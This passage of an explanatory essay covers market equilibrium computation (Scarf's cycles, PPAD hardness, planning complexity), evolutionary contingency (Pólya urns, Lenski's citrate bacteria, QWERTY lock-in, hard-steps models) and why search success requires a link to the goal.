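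The program found smaller circuits first and used them to reach the adder. When we add two numbers on paper, we work one column at a time and carry a digit to the next. A *full adder* does this for one column of a binary sum, adding the carry to one digit from each number. Full adders joined in a row can add longer numbers, so a three-digit adder needs only one more full adder to handle four digits.

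Arthur and Polak tested how much this mattered by removing the full adder from the shorter list of needs. The program then failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. Avida's populations also failed when they were rewarded only for EQU, but this search was more fragile, because removing a single need made it fail.

Adding more needs could also slow the search for a particular circuit. With the longer list, some runs took over 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder. These runs produced a wider range of useful circuits, but most of the program's work had little to do with addition.

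Arthur and Polak acknowledge that real inventors don't usually combine parts at random and aren't given a fixed list of needs. But the needs people already have can serve the same purpose as the list. Arthur suggests that radar might never have been developed without radio, which gave engineers a reason to make the components that radar would use. Similarly, German pencil makers had a reason to work with powdered graphite before anyone could make a good lead from it.

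Arthur and Polak also tried targets in which the correct output for each input was chosen at random. The program often couldn't reach these from its standard set of simpler needs. It also did worse when they replaced the simpler needs with random functions of similar size. An 8-bit adder repeats the same small circuit for each pair of digits, and that circuit is useful for much simpler sums. A random function usually has no such part for the program to find first.

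## Can a market settle on an answer in reasonable time?

The graphite example in the last section had a single price. In a whole economy, a higher graphite price also changes what people will pay for clay and soot, and it changes the incomes of everyone who sells them. A *general equilibrium* is a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good at once.

An example with two goods and two traders shows how it works. Ada starts with 20 loaves of bread and Ben with 12 pencils. Ada wants to hold three fifths of her wealth in pencils and the rest in bread, while Ben wants to hold half of his in each. Ada's wealth is 20 loaves, so if a pencil costs p loaves, she wants 12/p pencils. Ben's wealth is 12p loaves, so he wants to keep 6 pencils whatever the price.

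| Price of a pencil | Pencils Ada wants | Pencils Ben keeps | Total wanted (12 exist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 loaf | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 loaves | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 loaves | 4 | 6 | 10 |

At a price of 2 loaves per pencil, the demand for bread also matches the supply, because Ada keeps 8 loaves and Ben takes the other 12. They could find this price by raising the price when they want more pencils than exist and lowering it when some are left over.

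In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that equilibrium prices exist for any number of goods and traders, under fairly mild conditions. But Chen, Dai and colleagues (2009) note in *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* that the proof gives no fast way to compute those prices. The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem. One such theorem implies that if you crumple a map and drop it on an identical flat copy, some point on it must lie directly above its twin, but you still don't know which point.

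### Prices that go round in circles

In 1874, Léon Walras considered how a market might reach equilibrium (Cole, Fleischer and Rastogi, 2010). In the standard version of the process, called *tâtonnement* (French for "groping"), each price rises while demand exceeds supply and falls while supply exceeds demand, and nobody trades until every market balances. This process always reaches equilibrium when there are two goods.

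A market with only three goods can fail to settle on equilibrium prices. *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) describes three traders who each own one unit of a different good, say, bread, cheese and wine. The bread owner wants equal amounts of bread and cheese, the cheese owner wants equal amounts of cheese and wine, and the wine owner wants equal amounts of wine and bread. The market is in equilibrium only when all three prices are equal.

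Suppose wine costs 2 and the others cost 1:

| Trader owns | Income | Wants equal amounts of | Amount of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1 | Bread and cheese | 1/2 |
| Cheese | 1 | Cheese and wine | 1/3 |
| Wine | 2 | Wine and bread | 2/3 |

The traders want 7/6 units of bread, 5/6 of cheese and 1 of wine. Wine is the good with the wrong price, but it is the only one whose demand equals its supply, so at first its price stays the same while the price of bread rises and the price of cheese falls. Those changes reduce the demand for wine, and its price starts to fall, but by then bread is too expensive. Later cheese becomes the most expensive good, then wine again.

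Scarf proved that the cycle never ends if each price changes at a rate equal to the excess demand for its good. Under that rule, the product of the three prices and the sum of their squares stay constant, here at 2 and 6. Three equal prices whose squares sum to 6 would have a product of about 2.8, so the prices can never become equal.

Traders who want goods only in fixed proportions are an extreme case, but Scarf found similar cycles with more ordinary preferences and thought instability was probably common. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu later showed that the demands of sensible individuals can add up to almost any pattern of total demand. In the main reassuring case, all goods are *gross substitutes*, meaning a rise in the price of one increases demand for all the others. Prices then settle from any starting point.

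Scarf also allowed that the adjustment rule might be unrealistic. Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that an equilibrium can be unstable under one rule and stable under another. But rules that always converge need far more information. Simon and Saari (1978), in *Effective Price Mechanisms*, describe rules that use the effect of every price on the excess demand for every good, and show that no rule can always converge with much less information. With 1,000 goods, there are a million such effects. In Hayek's account of the tin market, by contrast, a buyer needs only the price of tin.

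*Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) tested Scarf's model with real people in a double auction, where participants made and accepted offers and no central figure adjusted the prices. Average prices converged when the model predicted convergence, and orbited in the predicted direction when it predicted orbits.

### How hard are the prices to compute?

A cleverer process might still find the prices quickly, unless the problem itself is hard. Computer scientists study problems of this kind using a class called *PPAD*, which is defined by a puzzle. An enormous set of points is joined into one-way chains, with at most one link into each point and at most one link out. Given the start of a chain, you must find the end of one. An end must exist, and the next link is always easy to find, but the chain may be exponentially long. PPAD contains the problems that can be translated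 into this puzzle, and a problem is *PPAD-complete* if it is as hard as any of them. Like PLS, the class behind Kaznatcheev's hard fitness landscapes, PPAD consists of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a generally fast method.

Chen and his colleagues found that a small change in preferences can make equilibrium prices hard to compute. If each extra unit of a good is always worth the same to a trader, an algorithm can find the prices in polynomial time. If the value of an extra unit can drop once, say after the fifth loaf of bread, the problem becomes PPAD-complete, even if each trader owns and wants only a few goods. Finding prices that only nearly balance supply and demand is also hard if the required accuracy is high.

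Their proof turns a game into a market. In a two-player game, a *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing only their own. Chen and his colleagues start with a market whose equilibrium prices always lie between 1 and 2, and use the amount by which each price exceeds 1 to represent how often a player makes a particular move. They then add traders with small holdings whose demands force these amounts to form an approximate Nash equilibrium. A fast method for finding the prices would therefore also find an approximate Nash equilibrium quickly, a problem already known to be PPAD-complete. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) reports a similar hardness result for markets where buyers arrive with money instead of goods.

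A computer can simulate traders who follow simple rules, so if no algorithm can find equilibrium quickly in every such market, these traders can't reach it quickly in every one either. Adding traders doesn't help much, for the same reason that a billion searchers could find only a slightly longer word by guessing. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) reports a related result, that no method of adjusting strategies can meet a few basic requirements and also lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

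These are worst-case results, and the hard markets are artificial, built to encode games. Several common assumptions make the problem easy. An algorithm can find the prices in polynomial time when traders spend fixed shares of their wealth on each good, as Ada and Ben do, or when the number of goods is small and fixed. With gross substitutes, a form of tâtonnement gets close to equilibrium quickly. Nobody has shown whether a whole economy fits the hard cases or the easy ones.

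### Trading in pairs

People trade without waiting for every market in the economy to balance. Axtell (2005), in *The Complexity of Exchange*, compares a central auctioneer who computes every price with small groups of people who trade whenever it benefits them. He argues that the auctioneer's task is implausibly hard, while trade between pairs ends in polynomial time. The number of trades grows in proportion to the number of traders and to the square of the number of goods. When trading stops, nobody can gain without someone else losing.

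The final outcome, however, depends on who met whom and what they agreed. Suppose Ada's first deal with Ben is 4 loaves for 4 pencils. They then trade the rest at whatever price balances supply and demand, which is now about 2.07 loaves:

| | Ada ends with | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All trade at the equilibrium price | 8 loaves, 6 pencils | 12 loaves, 6 pencils |
| Early deal at 1 loaf per pencil | 9.7 loaves, 7.0 pencils | 10.3 loaves, 5.0 pencils |

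The early deal shifts wealth from Ben to Ada, and no later trade that both would accept can restore the first outcome. Axtell accepts that different people will pay different prices for the same good and that trading changes the distribution of wealth. Some traders may end up worse off than if they had traded only among themselves.

Traders who deal only in pairs can also get stuck. In Scarf's economy, the trader with bread wants cheese, but the owner of the cheese has no use for bread. The other two pairs have the same problem, so no two traders can make a direct swap that helps both. All three have to trade together, or someone has to accept a good just to pass it on. Money solves this if everyone holds some and values it. Ghosal and Porter object that Axtell also assumes the members of each trading group know a great deal about one another, which real bargainers often don't.

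### Does an efficient market require P = NP?

Another well-known claim about markets and computation is the title of Maymin (2010), *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*. A market is *weak-form efficient*, the sense meant here, if nobody can predict future share prices from past ones. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP is an open question, but most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P.

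Maymin starts by counting strategies. On each past day, a trader could have bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stayed out, so n days allow 3^n strategies. For 250 days, roughly a year of trading, that is about 10^119. Checking whether one strategy made money takes a single pass through the data, but checking them all would take time that grows exponentially with n. Maymin argues that if P does not equal NP, traders will miss profitable patterns, and miss more as the price record gets longer.

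He sees a flaw in this version, since one strategy will always have called every day correctly by luck. He therefore considers only strategies that always respond in the same way to the same last t price movements. But having many such strategies doesn't make the search hard. A ten-day window has 1,024 possible patterns of rises and falls, so a trader who either bets on a rise or stays out after each pattern has 2^1,024 possible strategies. If all movements are the same size, the most profitable of these is to bet only after patterns that more often came before a rise than a fall, and one pass through the data can identify them. As with Arthur's combination lock, the choice for each pattern can be settled separately. Any hardness has to come from further restrictions on which strategies count.

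Price movements may also have no pattern to miss. If they were like coin tosses, nobody could predict them however much computing power they had, and the market would be efficient whether or not P equals NP.

Maymin supports his theory with data on momentum strategies, which buy shares that have recently risen, and with studies showing that profitable patterns tend to weaken after researchers publish them. The weakening is good evidence that traders can overlook patterns for a while, but ordinary research costs would explain that just as well as a theorem about exponential time.

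*Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) builds on Maymin's claim. It argues that competition pushes prices down to the cost of producing one more unit only if P and NP differ. Maymin's kind of efficiency requires them to be equal, so no market that meets the preprint's assumptions could be both competitive and efficient in his sense. The preprint compares this with Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's older paradox that nobody would pay to gather information if prices already contained all of it. The new result is only as secure as Maymin's. Whether P equals NP also can't explain why one industry is more competitive than another, because the answer is the same for every industry.

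### The planner's version of the problem

If equilibrium prices are hard to compute, a central planner has no obvious way around the difficulty. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimates how long it would take to plan the Soviet economy by *linear programming*, a method for getting the most of some weighted total of goods out of limited resources. The best guaranteed methods he describes take a number of steps proportional to

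(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints and ε is the permitted error. If m grows along with n, a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

In 1983 the Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products. Shalizi generously supposes that a computer could plan for that many in one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so the planner has to treat each product in each place as a separate quantity. With a thousand places, one plan would take about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, since computing time depends on the error only through its logarithm. Computing prices and letting people trade at them doesn't help either, because as far as anyone knows, computing the prices is just as hard.

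These figures also assume that making the ten-thousandth item costs as much as making the first. But a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel and a crew even with one passenger. Fixed costs like these generally make the planning problem intractable, and the standard proofs that markets work well don't hold when they are present.

Shalizi's estimate dates from 2012, and *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points to how much computing power companies now use for planning. But faster computers would not solve two other problems he raises. Factory managers may lie to the planner about what they can produce, and somebody has to decide how many towels are worth one coat. Firms avoid the second problem because they can compare everything by profit.

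Planners could make the calculation manageable by splitting the economy into parts and planning each as if the others hardly mattered. Shalizi observes that the parts would look a lot like firms. A market economy works in much the same way, without computing the best overall plan.

### What the equilibrium is good for

The *first welfare theorem* is the main reason to care whether a market reaches equilibrium. According to the theorem, every equilibrium is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Maymin discusses a different kind of efficiency. The theorem holds if people know what they are buying, take prices as given, always want more of something, and can trade everything that matters to them.

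To prove this for a simple exchange economy, suppose someone proposes a different division of the same goods that would make Ada better off and leave Ben at least as well off. Ada's new goods must cost more than her wealth, or she would have bought them already. Ben's must cost at least as much as his wealth, or he could have afforded something even better. Together the new bundles would cost more than all the goods in the economy. But they are the same goods, so no such division exists.

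The theorem doesn't single out one outcome. Both rows of the table for Ada and Ben are Pareto efficient, and so is giving Ada every loaf and every pencil. Under the *second welfare theorem*, society could reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing wealth and then letting people trade, if further conditions hold, which exclude fixed costs. In practice, the wealth people start with largely determines which outcome they get, and at the extreme, as Shalizi points out, a market can leave poor people to starve.

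The condition that people can trade everything that matters to them often fails. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the deal. Suppose a pencil factory sells each batch for $100, and the lacquer fumes from each batch do $30 of damage at the laundry next door:

| Batch | Cost to the factory | Factory's profit | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50 | $50 | $20 |
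| Second | $65 | $35 | $5 |
| Third | $80 | $20 | −$10 |
| Fourth | $95 | $5 | −$25 |

The factory makes all four batches and earns $110, but the laundry loses $120, so together they are $10 worse off than if the factory had shut. With two batches, they would be $25 better off than if it had shut. A charge of $30 a batch would give the factory a reason to stop at two. The laundry could also pay the factory to make only two, and any payment between $25 and $60 would benefit both. This bargain is much harder to arrange when the fumes drift over a whole town.

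### No easy money, and no single goal

Yudkowsky distinguishes between whether anyone can profit from a market's mistakes and whether the market serves people well. In one of his examples, 20,000 overconfident buyers compete for 10,000 houses. Professional investors may know that prices will fall, but they can't easily bet against individual houses, so prices stay too high. He calls such a market *inexploitable* because outsiders can't profit from its predictable error.

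A system is *adequate*, in his terms, if people have already taken the obvious opportunities to do a particular kind of good. Medical research could fail this test even if everyone in it were alert to opportunities. If researchers need citations and funders want prestige, a cheap treatment that brings neither may go untested, even if it would help many patients. A lone researcher who cared only about patients might still find no funder.

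John Wentworth and Nate Soares, who both work on the theory of AI alignment, disagreed about whether a market has a goal. Wentworth argued that a market can be impossible to drain of resources and still turn down sure gains. Suppose an outsider offers two trades involving Alice and Bob. In the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, even though the two trades together would have left them with two more peppers and the same number of mushrooms.

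Soares replied that sensible people would accept both trades, after which Alice would give Bob a pepper and each would be one pepper better off. A market could therefore have preferences about who gets what, even if it had none about total quantities. This requires that Alice and Bob can make side payments and agree on what is fair. Soares conceded that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses.

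Even with side payments, the participants' preferences alone don't determine a single ranking of outcomes. Ada prefers the result of the early bargain, and Ben prefers the result of trading at the equilibrium price. Whichever result they reach, neither can propose a further trade that the other would accept.

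## Would the same process arrive at the same design again?

Ada and Ben can reach either of two efficient divisions of their bread and pencils, depending on the bargain they make at the start. A game with coloured balls shows more simply how early accidents can have lasting effects. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Mathematicians call this a *Pólya urn*, after George Pólya, who studied it in the 1920s.

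The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of a second red is 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues are just as likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

| Draws so far | Possible shares of red in the urn | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 1/3 |
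| 3 | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 | 1/4 |

Any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has a chance of k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance of getting k reds in any order is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. When the urn holds 100 balls, red's share is as likely to be 1% as 50% or 99%.

Within a single run, however, the share of red balls settles toward a value that nobody can predict beforehand. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more draw changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the rises and falls balance on average. If 700 of those balls are red, the share will almost certainly stay within five points of 70%, however many draws follow.

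Selection can remove this dependence on early luck. Suppose each red draw adds two red balls, while each blue draw still adds one blue. Red's share then approaches 100% in every run, even one that begins with ten blue draws in a row. An evolving population could behave like either urn, because chance affects which mutations appear and selection favours some over others.

### Replaying the tape of life

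The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought the history of life depended heavily on accidents. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past, erasing everything that followed and letting it run again. He expected a very different result and doubted that anything like humans would evolve a second time.

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould described two different experiments. In one, the replay starts from identical conditions, and only chance events can change the outcome. In the other, the starting conditions differ slightly. With the urn, the first experiment starts again with the same two balls, and the second adds an extra blue ball before the first draw.

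*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains why earlier mutations might affect which later ones selection favours. With epistasis, a mutation's effect depends on which others are present. An early mutation can then make a later one useful or harmful, so populations that start with different mutations may evolve different designs. Without epistasis, a population's past would not affect which new mutations selection favoured. Arthur's any-order lock works this way, and every run ends with the same phrase.

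Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, emphasises how often evolution has repeated itself. Vertebrates and octopuses both have camera eyes, although their last common ancestor had at most a simple organ for sensing light. Biologists call it *convergence* when separate lineages evolve similar features. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), Conway Morris finds it among microbes too. Bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, separately evolved rotating motors that drive a whip-like tail. Both groups also have members that thrive in extreme heat or very salty water.

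Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, cite an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved about 40 times. Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, put the number at 10 or more. Such counts depend on how different two eyes must be to be treated as having separate origins. None of these eyes evolved entirely independently, because all animal eyes use opsins inherited from a common ancestor.

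The resulting designs also differ. In a vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light receptors and leave through a gap in the receptors, which creates a blind spot. In an octopus eye, the fibres run behind the receptors, so there is no blind spot.

Bains and Schulze-Makuch agree with Gould that a replay of evolution would not produce humans, but they expect functions such as vision to return. A function that many different combinations of chance events could produce will probably evolve repeatedly, with a different mechanism each time. One that needs a single set of conditions, which always develops given enough time, will evolve repeatedly by similar mechanisms. One that depends on a very improbable event will probably evolve once or not at all.

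Animals that live in similar ways can have very different anatomy. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of dead wood with their beaks. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, gnaws a hole and hooks the grub out with a long, thin finger. They differ because each lineage adapted a body part it had inherited, the beak in birds and the finger in primates. Blount and colleagues conclude that closely related lineages often evolve in similar ways, and that different outcomes become more likely the longer lineages have been apart.

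### One population in twelve

Microbes reproduce fast enough for researchers to run the replay on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later led the Avida experiment, started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. They live on a small daily ration of glucose. The liquid they grow in also contains plenty of citrate, but ordinary *E. coli* can't feed on it when oxygen is present.

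After about 15 years, or 31,500 generations, one population of *E. coli* began to grow on citrate. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations. The mutation responsible might be extremely rare, in which case this population was lucky. Or it might be an ordinary mutation that works only in cells that already carry certain others.

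The researchers had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so they could restart evolution from different points in the population's past. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often. Some mutation present by generation 20,000 had therefore made the change more likely, long before any cell could grow on citrate.

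Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, identified an earlier mutation that altered an enzyme the cell uses to process food. This mutation kept the first citrate users, which were very bad at using citrate, from dying out. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that timing also mattered, because the lineage had to keep its potential to benefit from citrate until competition eased.

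None of the other eleven populations has evolved the ability to grow on citrate. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) confirm this but dispute that the trait is hard to evolve. In 2016, they and Dustin Van Hofwegen grew *E. coli* in conditions where citrate was the main food and obtained 46 separate citrate-using strains, some within a dozen generations.

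The two results are compatible. Lenski's flasks received glucose every day, so a cell that used citrate poorly gained little, whereas in the 2016 experiment such a cell could grow while its neighbours starved. The chance of repeating an outcome therefore depends on the conditions of the replay as well as on the starting organism. One success in twelve is too little evidence to estimate that chance precisely, because it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 40%.

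In other respects, replicate populations are often much more alike. Across many such experiments, Blount and colleagues found that populations resemble one another most in overall fitness, less in their physical traits and least in their mutations. Populations that do equally well in the conditions where they evolved tend to differ more in how well they do when researchers move them to other conditions. Lenski's procedure can reliably produce bacteria that grow faster on glucose, but not a particular mutation or the ability to use citrate.

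Populations can evolve in similar ways even when later changes depend on earlier ones. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports that populations were extremely similar and that one mutation often depended on another. If nearly every population acquires the same first mutation, a second that depends on it can appear in nearly all of them too.

### Forms that mutation produces more often

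The same design may also recur because mutation produces it more often than the alternatives, whether or not selection favours it. Johnston, Ahnert and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary Dynamics in a Simple Model of Self-Assembly*, studied this with simulated square tiles that stick together at their edges. The genome is a string of binary digits that specifies what is on each edge of each kind of tile.

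Suppose there is only one kind of tile, with a different type of patch on each of two neighbouring edges, and each type sticks only to the other. Four copies of this tile will join into a larger square, leaving no patch exposed, so growth stops. An irregular four-tile shape needs more kinds of tile, so more of the genome has to be right.

With two kinds of tile and eight types of edge, the genome has 24 binary digits, which allows about 16.8 million genomes. Every digit that makes no difference to a shape doubles the number of genomes that build it. If one shape requires particular values for 10 digits and another for 20, then 16,384 genomes build the first and only 16 build the second. Random changes to the genome will produce the first shape far more often.

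In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, the physicist Ard Louis and their colleagues reported a similar bias in protein complexes, RNA shapes and a model of gene regulation. A symmetric structure needs fewer instructions because it repeats the same piece. Random mutation is more likely to produce a short instruction such as "repeat this piece six times" than a long one that places six different pieces.

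Symmetric structures may also work better, so selection could be part of the explanation. But because of the bias, a replay could produce many of the same simple forms without selection for them. The bias would also make an intricate, irregular form less likely to evolve, just as common RNA shapes can crowd out rare but fitter ones.

### Inventions and standards

Different inventors also arrive at the same design. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, and Conté and Hardtmuth apparently each worked out how to bake graphite with clay. Ogburn and Thomas thought an invention becomes nearly inevitable once its ingredients exist and people want it.

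The historian Derek de Solla Price showed that simultaneous invention can be common without being inevitable. In his example, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, about 368 apples go untouched, 368 have one hand on them and 264 have two or more. So 42% of the touched apples have more than one hand on them, even though over a third of all the apples are untouched. Lists of repeated inventions and convergent animals likewise leave out the inventions nobody made and the features that never evolved. Inventors of the same period also share books, materials and customers, so comparing their work is more like replaying history from last year than from the distant past.

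Luck may matter more in determining which of several competing designs becomes the standard. In 1989 W. Brian Arthur analysed technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose people arrive one at a time to buy keyboard A or keyboard B, and each buyer is equally likely to prefer A by $10 or B by $10. Each existing user of a keyboard also makes it worth $1 more to the next buyer, because teachers and spare parts are easier to find.

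At first, all the buyers choose their favourite keyboard. Once one keyboard is 11 users ahead, even people who prefer the other buy it, so its lead keeps growing. Until then, each buyer is equally likely to choose either keyboard, so it takes 11², or 121, buyers on average for one to get 11 ahead. Each keyboard has an even chance at the start, but one always takes over the market, which economists call *lock-in*. Arthur showed that a market can also lock in to the worse technology if the better one starts out less attractive and would have improved only with use.

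Paul David had offered QWERTY, the usual layout of English-language keyboards, as a real example in 1985. It dates from the 1870s, when typewriter makers were trying to stop the metal type bars from jamming. Typists learned it because offices had it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

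Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy's study was badly designed and that Dvorak may have been involved in it. A government study in 1956 found no benefit from retraining, and later research found only a small advantage for his layout. They also pointed out that the owner of a much better technology has a reason to subsidise its first users, which makes a large mistake less likely to last.

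Their evidence seriously weakens the claim that typists are stuck with a bad keyboard. It doesn't show that QWERTY would win again, because several layouts might have been about equally good. Whether lock-in is wasteful depends on how much better the alternatives were, but even if the accident that led to it did no harm, rerunning the process can produce a different design.

### Are minds a likely result?

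Intelligence is harder to judge than eyes or keyboards, because only intelligent beings can ask how likely it was. If the universe has enough planets, observers will exist whether intelligence evolves on half of all habitable planets or on one in a billion, and all of them will find that it evolved in their own past. Its evolution on Earth therefore does little to show which figure is closer to the truth, although some philosophers disagree and argue that our existence favours theories on which observers are common. Octopus eyes are easier to interpret, because people could have existed to notice if octopuses had never evolved them.

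In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligent life is rare. Humans appeared about 5 billion years after Earth formed, roughly halfway through the Sun's stable life. Carter saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star, so he thought it was probably much shorter or much longer. He favored the longer time, because if it were much shorter we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. Most planets would then never produce observers, and the few that did would tend to do so late.

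This argument led to the *hard-steps model*, in which intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected timing on the rare planets where all the steps happen. If the planet is habitable for a time H, step number m comes on average at

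m × H/(n + 1).

A very rare step is almost equally likely to happen at any moment. The dates of the n steps are therefore like n points dropped at random on a line, which on average divide it into n + 1 equal parts. The result doesn't depend on exactly how unlikely each step is.

Watson also allows for delays during which the next step can't happen. For example, oxygen took about half a billion years to build up in the atmosphere after oxygen-releasing photosynthesis evolved. If the delays add up to D, the steps have only H − D in which to happen by chance, and the average date of the last step becomes (nH + D)/(n + 1). The table uses his figures of 5.7 billion years for H and 1.5 billion for D. Humans arrived at about 4.6 billion years.

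| Hard steps | Last step, no delays | Last step, with delays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 billion years | No earlier step to cause a delay |
| 2 | 3.8 billion years | 4.3 billion years |
| 3 | 4.3 billion years | 4.7 billion years |
| 4 | 4.6 billion years | 4.9 billion years |

Four steps fit best without delays, and two or three fit best with them. Watson counts the arrival of humans as one step. His main candidates for the others are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the origin of eukaryotes, the complex cells that make up animals and plants. But the date of the last step on a single planet is weak evidence for the number of steps. With two steps and no delays, that date has a standard deviation of about 1.3 billion years, more than the difference between the average dates for two steps and four.

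Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. The usual candidates seem improbable mainly because each apparently happened only once, but other versions may have died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic bodies from bacteria about 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants. Biologists know of only three such species. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we probably wouldn't know about them.

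The first success can also prevent a second by using up the available resources or destroying the conditions that made it possible. Once photosynthesis had made the air rich in oxygen, for example, life could no longer begin as it had in the oxygen-free atmosphere of the early Earth.

Mills and colleagues argue that humans evolved late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably provided that for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. That still leaves about 400 million years before humans appeared. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have evolved during that time, so he counts humans as an unlikely step. Mills and colleagues point out that other animals share most of the separate abilities behind human technology, such as tool use and problem solving,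 and that humans may have driven their closest rivals to extinction.

They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and Watson accepts that their alternative is defensible. Telescopes may be able to test the two models against each other. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be very rare on other planets if photosynthesis that releases oxygen was a hard step, but common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if there were no hard steps. Some lifeless processes also produce oxygen, so astronomers would want to find a gas such as methane alongside it.

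### When the search space itself changes

A replay could also differ in which designs are possible. Erwin (2017), in *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, objects to treating evolution only as a search through possibilities that already exist. He accepts that view for short RNA chains, where researchers can list every sequence of a given length and largely predict how it folds. But genomes grow and shrink, and new kinds of change become possible, such as the transfer of genes between species.

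Early animals evolved new ways to control genes and new signals between cells, which let them build bodies from many types of cell. Any animal needs roughly 18,000 to 20,000 genes, so Erwin attributes the differences in complexity between animals to how those genes are regulated. He argues that such changes create new spaces of possible bodies, which evolution then searches.

Convergence is weaker evidence that life has few options when the converging lineages started out alike. Tunas, dolphins and some extinct marine reptiles have similar streamlined bodies, partly because swimming fast makes the same physical demands on all of them. But they are all vertebrates and started with much the same body plan. Their similarity may show that there are few good designs for a fast-swimming vertebrate, but it doesn't show what other kinds of body could have evolved.

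Arthur and Polak's circuits show a milder version of the same effect. The set of possible circuits never changed, but each circuit the program kept became a component, which changed what the program was likely to build next.

Erwin's objection depends partly on how one defines the search space. If the space includes DNA sequences of every length, evolution only ever reaches new parts of it. But what a DNA sequence produces depends on the cell that contains it. A rabbit's complete DNA would not have produced a rabbit in any cell alive two billion years ago. It needs an egg cell very like a rabbit's and a mother to carry the embryo, and both had to evolve first.

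## Why does reaching a chosen goal need a link between the search and the goal?

Someone who wanted rabbits two billion years ago could not have counted on evolution to produce them, even if it was certain to produce equally complex animals. Wanting rabbits would have had no effect on which organisms survived.

Suppose someone picks k of N possible designs at random as a goal, with every set of k designs equally likely. A process then produces one of the N designs. It can use any method, as long as the choice of goal doesn't affect it. How likely is the result to be one of the k?

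Take any one design, such as a rabbit. Since the goal contains k of the N designs and the draw favours none of them, the chance that it contains the rabbit is k/N. The same is true of every other design. If the process produces design number 1 with probability r₁, design number 2 with probability r₂ and so on, its chance of success is

r₁ × k/N + r₂ × k/N + … = k/N,

because the probabilities r₁, r₂ and so on add up to 1.

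If a goal is drawn at random, with no link to the search, the search has exactly the same chance of meeting it as a blind draw. When five designs out of a million meet the goal, that chance is 1 in 200,000, even for a process that builds a superb machine every time. Making m different products raises the chance to at most mk/N, where k is the number of designs that meet the goal and N is the number of possible designs. A process may exert hundreds of bits of optimisation by its own standard without being any more likely to meet a goal that someone else drew.

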